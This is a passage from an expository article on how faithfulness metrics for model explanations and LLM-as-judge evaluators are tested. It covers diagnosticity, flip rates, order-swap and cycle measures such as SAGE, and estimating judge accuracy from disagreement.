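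The explanations may not be perfect either. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if a = 0. If a = 1, it checks b and outputs 6 for b = 0 and 8 for b = 1. In the training data, 1% of examples have a = 0 and the rest are split evenly on b. If each feature's weight is its reduction in impurity, b gets the larger weight, because checking b reduces the variance of the labels by 0.99 and checking a reduces it by 0.49. But for an input with a = b = 1, changing a lowers the output by 8 and changing b lowers it by only 2, so it would be correct for a metric to penalize this explanation.

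The design also leaves out bad explanations, so a metric that returned 1 for everything would pass on the three scores where 1 is perfect. Researchers have to test a metric on both good and bad explanations to find out whether it can tell them apart.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, test metrics on pairs of explanations for the same output. If u is the more faithful explanation and v the less faithful one, the diagnosticity of a metric F is

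D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v | u is more faithful than v)

In practice, this is the share of pairs in which the more faithful explanation gets the better score. A metric that assigned continuous scores at random would get 0.5. Here is an example with ten pairs, in which a higher score is better:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
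| More faithful | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Less faithful | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The more faithful explanation gets the better score in every pair except 4, 7 and 10, so diagnosticity is 0.7. Ten pairs are too few to rule out luck, since choosing at random would do at least this well 17% of the time.

Ties count as misses. If the metric returned 1 for scores above 0.6 and 0 for the rest, only pairs 1 and 3 would still be wins and the other eight would be ties. Diagnosticity would drop to 0.2, although the metric would no longer rank any pair the wrong way round. A metric that returned 0 or 1 by coin toss would get 0.25 on average, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for metrics with only two possible scores.

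Chan and colleagues paired an explanation from an attribution method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with one that gave each word in the text a random importance. They labelled the random explanation as the less faithful of the two. Some of these labels could be wrong, but they prove that if the chance of a wrong label is at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, a result of 0.75 means a true value between 0.70 and 0.80. They presume that ε is small because attribution methods, unlike random numbers, draw on the model's behaviour.

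They tested six metrics on two types of text classifier, BERT and a convolutional network, using two collections of film reviews and one of news articles. Each combination had 8,000 pairs. The averages were as follows:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| Sufficiency | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words are added) | 0.733 | 0.749 |
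| Correlation of importance with output probability | 0.669 | 0.710 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 0.676 | 0.640 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 0.081 | 0.105 |

The last metric returns only 0 or 1, and removing one word rarely changes the label, so it gives both explanations in most pairs the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need at most five runs of the model per explanation.

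Other experiments have given much lower values. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. The "soft" versions it proposes reached 0.529 and 0.462. The results varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a metric's diagnosticity on film reviews may not hold for other texts.

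Comparison with random explanations is also an easy test. Chan and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last under sufficiency and first under the share of words to remove. Yet on the same collection of reviews and the same type of network, both metrics had scored above chance against random explanations, with diagnosticity of 0.715 and 0.638. These scores are therefore little help in deciding which metric to trust when comparing two serious explanations.

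The pairs may also favour some metrics. One of the attribution methods, Word Omission, deletes each word and records the fall in probability, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) makes the comparison harder by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method. The correct ranking of the resulting versions is known, and a good metric should reproduce it. This tests finer differences, but the errors are still random, while a real attribution method may err systematically.

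### Editing the reason for an answer

Random text would be far too easy a test for metrics that score a language model's written explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead create wrong explanations that sound as plausible as the right ones. For a question such as whether Paris is the capital of France, they edit one copy of the model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation that cites Berlin is faithful to the first copy, and the one that cites London is not. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric, applied to the first copy, gives the faithful explanation the better score.

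In the main experiments, the edit was a new fact placed in the prompt, and the researchers supplied explanations that stated this fact. They used four tasks:

- Fact-checking works like the Paris example.
- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". In one copy Paris is no longer the capital, so only the explanation that Paris is a city in France is faithful.
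- In object counting, the model might count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture, the answer is still two.
- Multi-hop reasoning combines several facts, one of which has been changed.

They tested seven metrics. Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. The other four alter a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Early Answering cuts off part of it, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error. These three rate the reasoning as more faithful when the answer's probability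 changes more. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning and rates it as more faithful when the probability changes less.

These are the scores for two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), in that order in each cell:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
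| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
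| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing did best overall, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, but never by much, and the difference was significant in only five. CC-SHAP was also close to chance outside the analogy task. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning, although that task had only 200 questions, so a score would have needed to reach about 0.57 to be significant.

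The scores near zero for Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits mostly come from ties. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced Filler Tokens to a yes-or-no score, that metric's result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

Gemma's 0.280 for Filler Tokens on the same task is too far below 0.5 to be chance. This is possibly because the faithful explanation only repeats a fact already in the prompt, so replacing it with dots changes little. The unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt, so removing it may change the answer's probability more. The metric would then be detecting which text influenced the answer. If the inserted text did influence the answer, calling it unfaithful may be wrong.

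### Did the edits work?

An edited fact makes a good answer key only if the model uses it. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to the two explanations in each pair, assuming the faithful one should get the higher probability. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits conflicted with widely known facts.

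Wrong labels can make a good metric look bad. If a share q of the labels is wrong and a metric picks the truly better explanation with probability d, regardless of the label, then

measured diagnosticity = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q

With d = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the result is 0.42. CC-SHAP's high scores for Gemma and low scores for Qwen on the analogy task are therefore hard to interpret. The probability check is indirect, since a sentence can be more probable merely because of its wording.

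To check the labels another way, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which edits a model's parameters instead of its prompt. For fact-checking, Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459 and Early Answering from 0.752 to 0.484. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and conclude that the editing method makes little difference. But Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits score near zero both times, which alone produces a high correlation. Without those two metrics, the published scores have a correlation of −0.37.

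The two high scores also fell when Qwen wrote its own explanations, to 0.475 for Filler Tokens and 0.504 for Early Answering. Scores did not consistently improve with model size. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the Paraphrasing score rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

### From planted cases to real ones

Zhang and colleagues point out that their test can only expose failures. An attribution method that fails on one network can't be faithful on every network of that type, but passing on one is little evidence that it is faithful on the rest. The same logic applies to metrics, provided the toy model is of the same type as the target. Decision trees are a doubtful substitute for image classifiers because a tree depends on a few scattered pixels, so changing one can alter its prediction, whereas a convolutional network responds to local patterns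 that usually survive the loss of a pixel.

Human labels on real explanations would avoid the need for toy models, but they can also be wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a metric against human labels of models' reasoning and found that the benchmark's documentation did not match its data on the meaning of the four label codes. The paper had to work out the meaning from the data, partly by reproducing published accuracy figures.

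Some pairs of explanations, like the two rankings of the features in 3a + 2b, have no correct label until someone decides what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues note that showing how reliably a metric measures a requirement does not show that the requirement is the right one. Tests with planted cases mostly avoid this problem because one explanation in each pair, such as a set of random numbers, is bad for any purpose. These tests leave out the kind of pair developers face when they choose between two reasonable attribution methods.

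## What does a judge's consistency say about its accuracy?

Automated judges usually compare two reasonable answers to the same question, a kind of pair that planted tests leave out. Without a reference answer, users can't look up which one the judge should prefer, but they can check whether its verdicts are consistent. They can repeat a comparison, swap the order of the two answers, or have the judge compare three or more answers in pairs and look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

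### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable word.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected 29 pairs of good answers and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each pair 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

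flip rate = 1 − max(number for A, number for B, number of ties) / number of trials

If 43 of 50 verdicts favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate over both judges was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most pairs got stable verdicts, but for each judge, eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20%. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

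These flips may not all be random. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always chose the answer shown first would have a flip rate near 50% even if it were deterministic. Yagubyan attributes the flips at temperature zero to small variations in the provider's computations. If that experiment also randomised the order, position could explain some of those flips, including those for the one pair with a flip rate of 50%.

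In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), none of the four small open models changed a verdict when it saw 100 pairs again in the same order. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

Larger judges on a cloud service do vary at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of Gemini's noise averaged out, and it put the same models in its top three in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

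Repeating the question and taking a majority vote also reduces the noise. Yagubyan calculates that 11 trials are enough, on average, for the majority to match that of all 50 trials with 95% probability. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-trial majority "incorrect", but that majority comes from the judge's own verdicts and may be wrong. If a judge chose the worse answer in 49 of 50 trials, those 49 verdicts would count as correct.

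A more repeatable judge can therefore be less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores agreed less with human ratings overall. The gap was widest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen. LLaMA did better on instruction following, where its correlation was 0.46 and Qwen's was 0.15.

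### Reliability statistics from a single run

Some statistics from classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of test scores, are meant to estimate reliability without repeated trials or labels. Zhu shows how three of them can mislead. The first is the internal-consistency coefficient that was almost the same for Claude Haiku 4.5's marks and the correct marks. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate fixed and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68.

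The other two statistics use a pass mark, such as satisfying at least five of the ten checklist elements. The dependability index compares true scores with observed scores by their average squared distance from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often an answer would get the same pass or fail result on the whole set. Both statistics lie between 0 and 1, so a reader could easily mistake them for the share of correct decisions. In each pair of values below, the first comes from the judge's marks and the second from the correct marks.

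| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability index | Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

If either statistic measured the judge's accuracy, the correct marks would get 1. At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge gets a higher dependability index than a marker who makes no mistakes, probably because the judge is lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which raised the average total by about half an element. The correct totals average 5.45, so leniency moves scores away from a pass mark of 4 or 5, which raises the index, and towards a pass mark of 6 or 7, which lowers it.

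Zhu suggests that users without labels vary the judge's instructions instead. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Users can also swap the order of the answers, which has the advantage that a judge without errors would pass whatever answers it compared.

### Two measures of contradiction

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite built from order swaps and cycles. A judge compares every pair among n answers to a question, once in each order. Let yᵢⱼ be the verdict when answer i comes first: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores the order always gives yᵢⱼ = −yⱼᵢ.

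Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs that break this rule:

IPI = (number of pairs with yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, in which ties are allowed:

TOV = min over rankings O of Σ [yᵢⱼ ≠ pᵢⱼ], summed over all i ≠ j

Here pᵢⱼ is the verdict that ranking O implies, and each bracket counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

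Suppose a judge compares three answers and gives these verdicts:

| Pair | Preferred when the first-named answer comes first | Preferred when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | C | C |

Presentation order never changes the judge's preferences, so IPI is 0. But the preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so at least one of the three must be wrong if "better" means the same thing throughout. The cycle doesn't show which one. Reversing the preference between A and C would make the verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C. TOV is 2 because the sum counts that reversal once for each presentation order.

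Now suppose the judge chose whichever of A and C came first. Only one of its two verdicts on that pair would fit the ranking A, B, C, so TOV would be 1, while IPI would be 1/3. Every pair whose verdict changes with the order adds at least 1 to TOV, so with 15 pairs, TOV is at least 15 × IPI.

### Results for thirteen judges

SAGE has 650 questions, drawn from the judge benchmark RewardBench 2 and from real chatbot conversations, with six answers to each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. Each set requires 19,500 verdicts, which Feng and colleagues estimate would cost less than $7 with a cheap model. They tested thirteen models available in 2025, including these five:

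| Judge | IPI, easy | TOV, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.091 | 0.250 | 4.079 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 1.326 | 0.269 | 4.350 | 4.04 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.158 | 0.436 | 6.700 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 2.485 | 0.460 | 7.756 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 3.410 | 0.573 | 8.869 | 8.60 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge on both sets, but even its verdict depended on the order in a quarter of the hard pairs. (The paper's summary says much the same of GPT-5, which doesn't fit GPT-5-Chat's 0.436.)

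The last column shows that TOV adds little to the swap test. Across all thirteen judges and both sets, 15 × IPI makes up between 89% and 99% of TOV. Nearly all of TOV therefore comes from pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the order changes, although Feng and colleagues present it as a measure of global coherence. Cycles like the one in the example can account for only the remaining 1% to 11%.

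Other researchers count cycles directly. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) divides the number of cycles by the number of possible triples. Random verdicts would give 25% on this measure, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which leaves out triples that it considers untestable for cycles, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A Gemini 2.5 model was the least coherent of these three, although Gemini 2.5 models did best on SAGE. The results may depend on the answers being compared as much as on the judge, since *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found more cycles among items of similar quality.

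Cycles in a judge's preferences can distort leaderboards that compare every model with one baseline. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) attributes this observation to earlier research on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and B is the baseline, A ranks above C because A beats B and C loses to B. Yet the judge prefers C to A when it compares them directly.

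### Fixed criteria, panels and debates

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, so they had each judge write a rubric once per question and use it for every comparison. This reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, and they conclude that judges' criteria do shift. But most of the instability remained, so either shifting criteria are a minor cause or judges don't apply their own rubrics consistently. The result also doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a rubric that rewards the wrong quality could also make a judge more consistent.

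Panels that combined three models' verdicts were usually more consistent than their best member, but the gains were small for strong models. IPI on the hard set fell from 0.250 to 0.245 for a panel that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. IPI on the easy set fell from 0.133 to 0.116 for a panel of three weaker models.

Debates between several copies of the same model mostly made the verdicts less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, IPI on the hard set rose from 0.386 to 0.651, and a higher IPI means less consistency. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the effect depends on the baseline. Its IPI on that set after debate was 0.518, which is lower than the 0.649 reported for the same comparison without debate but higher than the 0.413 in the main results.

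Judges can also contradict themselves between formats. Feng and colleagues had each judge score the hard answers individually, then checked whether it preferred the higher-scoring answer in each pair when comparing the two directly. The two formats agreed for 40.3% of pairs with Llama-3.1-8B and 32.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama was therefore more consistent than Gemini on this test, although it had the worst IPI and Gemini had the best.

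### A minimum number of errors

If the answers to a question have a correct ranking, possibly with ties, then the correct verdicts contain no contradictions. The number of wrong verdicts a judge gives is therefore at least its TOV. Six answers produce 30 verdicts per question, so at least TOV/30 of them are wrong. On the hard set, this means an error rate of at least 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at least 29.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

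The bound requires a single correct ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how cycles can arise when a model mixes several coherent sets of preferences. For example, one answer might be the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most complete. The judge's mistake would then be changing criteria between comparisons, even though each verdict could be correct by the criterion used.

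TOV doesn't put an upper bound on a judge's errors. Suppose the correct ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and the answers have 100, 200 and 300 words. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose C over B, B over A and C over A, whichever answer it sees first. Its IPI and TOV are both 0, even though all its verdicts are wrong. A judge that calls every pair a tie also scores 0 on both, since "all equal" is a valid ranking.

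*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges, but the same argument applies to any feature by which answers can be ranked, such as confidence or politeness. The argument also means the bounds can't establish which of two judges is better. Gemini's 13.6% and Llama's 29.6% are both minimum error rates, so Gemini's true rate could in principle be higher than Llama's.

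Contradictions can still be useful warnings about individual verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses sensitivity to answer order as one of several signals for deciding which verdicts a human should review.

### Is a consistent judge usually more accurate?

Feng and colleagues tested this on 599 of their questions for which RewardBench 2 provides correct labels. They ranked the thirteen judges by error rate and by each SAGE measure. The error-rate ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the IPI ranking and 0.88 with the TOV ranking. On LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately deceptive answers, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.79. They conclude that SAGE can stand in for a measure of accuracy.

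The thirteen judges range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that is better at most tasks will probably be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on many tests of general ability might therefore correlate with accuracy similarly. A more demanding test would compare judges of similar ability, or check whether consistency predicts accuracy better than a general ability score does.

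Even a correlation of 0.89 leaves room for a poor choice at the top. If SAGE placed the eight weakest of thirteen judges correctly and the five best in exactly the reverse order, the rank correlation would be

1 − 6 × (4² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 4²) / (13 × 168) ≈ 0.89

A developer who then picked the most consistent judge would get the fifth best. Nothing suggests that this happened in the experiment, but the coefficient alone can't rule it out.

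Norman and colleagues tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026. They measured position bias as how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from 50%. They also measured the judges' agreement with the labels of several benchmarks using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Calculated from their published figures, the rank correlation between low position bias and high kappa is about 0.61 on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objectively correct answers, but only 0.15 on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences.

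These values aren't directly comparable with SAGE's. This measure of position bias captures only a net preference, so flips towards the first answer cancel out flips towards the second. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences can change their ranking. Still, the relationship between consistency and accuracy looks much less dependable than it does from the 0.89 alone.

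Some individual judges also don't fit the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a stronger position bias than GPT-4o (0.125 versus 0.045) but chose the correct answer on more JudgeBench items (80% versus 67%). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position biases, yet both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated trials, so a user who tested them only by repeating the question would have rated them as excellent.

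### Errors that stay the same

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often a consistent model answers questions incorrectly. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then varied features such as wording, language and option order. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high.

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
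|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But so many answers were consistent that they accounted for 60% of all errors. For 77.7% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so neither a majority vote nor a stricter threshold would have caught them.

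How often consistent answers are wrong also depends on the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found high self-consistency in 77% of entries on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 48% of those entries were wrong. The error rate for consistent answers on the finance questions was about 6%, so a user who expected the same rate on GPQA Diamond would have been far too confident.

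A judge's ability to assess answers is connected to its ability to answer the questions itself, though these are different tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges without a reference answer agreed with financial experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question would then tend to prefer responses containing that answer, whatever order they are presented in and without cycles in its preferences.

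### The human comparison

Feng and colleagues also applied SAGE to 20 graduate-level participants, who compared answers to 50 questions. Their IPI was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, and their TOV was 2.239 and 6.523. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent by both measures. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard.

However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could repeat an earlier verdict from memory. A flip can therefore mean that two people disagree. If one participant always prefers the shorter answer and another always prefers the more thorough one, both are consistent, but a pair they share will count as unstable whenever their preferences conflict. The models' flips can't come from this kind of disagreement, because the same model judged both orders. A comparable test would show the first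 order to one model and the second to a different model, so disagreements between the models would also count as flips. Yagubyan's two judges, for example, had different majority verdicts on 7 of 29 pairs.

Differences between people could also explain why TOV was so high on the hard set. Flipped pairs account for about 5.0 of the TOV (15 × 0.332), which leaves 1.5 for other contradictions, compared with 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Social choice theorists have long known that pooling the preferences of several coherent voters can produce cycles, and pooling the verdicts of several annotators can do the same. The human scores are therefore evidence that people disagree about which answers are good, but they don't show how often one person would contradict themselves.

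## What does disagreement among judges reveal?

People who disagree about which answer is better may want different things from an answer. But if each item has one correct label, disagreement proves that at least one judge made a mistake. Suppose two judges label the same 100 answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and differ on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so they made at least 30 errors between them, and one judge made at least 15.

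The other 70 answers could contain no errors or 140, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on each. If D is the number of items on which the judges differ and W is the number on which both are wrong, then

errors of both judges together = D + 2W

Anyone can count D, but counting W takes an answer key. Methods that estimate accuracy from disagreement have to make an assumption about W.

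### Alarms that need no answer key

Without any such assumption, a user can still show that some judges fall short of a standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm that goes off when no possible answer key would let all the judges meet the standard. If the standard is 90% accuracy, two judges may make at most 20 errors in total on 100 items, so 30 disagreements set off the alarm. If the standard is 80%, they may make up to 40 errors, so the same 30 disagreements do not set it off.

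With more than two labels, the procedure goes through every possible composition of the answer key. For 25 comparisons with the labels "model A", "model B" and "tie", there are 351 compositions, such as 8 As, 9 Bs and 8 ties. For each composition, it works out how many verdicts each judge could have got right. For instance, a judge that called only three ties can't have got more than three of the eight ties right.

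This version uses only the number of times each judge gave each label. It would not detect a problem with two judges whose label counts matched but who never gave the same item the same label. Counting how often the judges agree on individual items would detect it, since at most one of them can be right about each item.

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors. The standard is at least 50% accuracy on each label, and the paper reports that the alarm goes off. But the published counts allow an answer key under which both judges pass:

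| GPT-4's verdict | Authors' verdict | Number of comparisons | Possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | B |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | A | 1 | Tie |
| Tie | B | 6 | B |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on all 3 As, 10 of 18 Bs and all 4 ties. The authors are right on all 3 As, all 18 Bs and 3 of 4 ties. A correctly computed alarm would therefore not have gone off, even though both judges fell short by the votes of human experts. GPT-4 recognised only 1 of 4 As and the authors only 1 of 7 ties, but the two judges didn't disagree enough for their answers alone to prove a failure.

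The alarm gives no false positives as long as the items have right answers, even if the judges share errors. However, it can't identify which judge is at fault or show that a judge is good. Two judges that agree on everything will never set it off, because their verdicts might all be correct.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Estimating each judge's accuracy requires a stronger assumption. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that treats the right answers as hidden and estimates them together with the judges' error rates. The method can start by using the majority vote as a provisional answer key and calculating each judge's error rates from it. It then recomputes how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The basic model assumes that the judges' errors are independent of one another once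 the right answer is fixed.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that half the items are truly "yes", and each judge is as likely to be wrong on a "yes" as on a "no". Code the verdicts as +1 and −1. If a judge has accuracy a, the product of its verdict and the right answer is +1 with probability a and −1 with probability 1 − a, so it averages 2a − 1. For two independent judges with accuracies a and b,

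average product of their verdicts = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Let judges A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so their values of 2a − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. A user who sees only these products can recover A's value:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

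Suppose B and C share some errors, so that their product is 0.54 instead of 0.24. Their accuracies haven't changed, but they are both wrong on 13.5% of items, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The formula returns about 0.77 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.80 for C, which ranks A last even though it is the best judge. B and C look reliable because they agree so often, and A looks worse because it differs from them.

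The correlation between B's and C's errors in this example is about 0.41. If every pair had an error correlation of 0.4, the formula would return about 0.91, 0.91 and 0.83. It would still rank the judges correctly, though A and B would be nearly tied, and it would make all three look better than they are. The formula ranked A last in the example because some pairs shared more errors than others.

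Three judges aren't enough to detect this, because three accuracies can fit the three products exactly even when those accuracies are wrong. A fourth judge allows a check. If all four are independent, the product for A and D times the product for B and C must equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D. Suppose D has an accuracy of 0.75 and shares no errors with the others. The first calculation gives 0.40 × 0.54 = 0.216 and the second gives 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096. The results differ, so some judges must share errors.

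But the check doesn't show which ones. The same products would arise if B and C were independent, with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80, and A and D shared errors, with accuracies of about 0.77 and 0.67. In this simple model, both explanations predict the same frequency for each combination of verdicts, so collecting more items wouldn't distinguish them.

### Better than chance

The formula also doesn't determine the sign of 2a − 1, because it gives only the square. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would therefore produce the same agreement as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) discusses this label-flipping problem. The usual remedy is to assume that judges are mostly better than chance.

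This isn't guaranteed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, chose the right answer in 46.3% of comparisons on LLMBar, the benchmark with deliberately deceptive answers. The 95% confidence interval just includes 50%.

Even judges that are better than chance may not give enough information to rank the models they assess. Vossler and colleagues prove that the number of score levels affects whether they do. If a judge marks answers only as right or wrong, and its error rates are the same for every model, the model with more "right" marks is better. The size of the difference remains unknown because the judge's accuracy is unknown.

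With three or more levels, the ranking itself can be undetermined. Suppose a judge gives these scores to the answers of two models:

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 40% | 28% | 32% |

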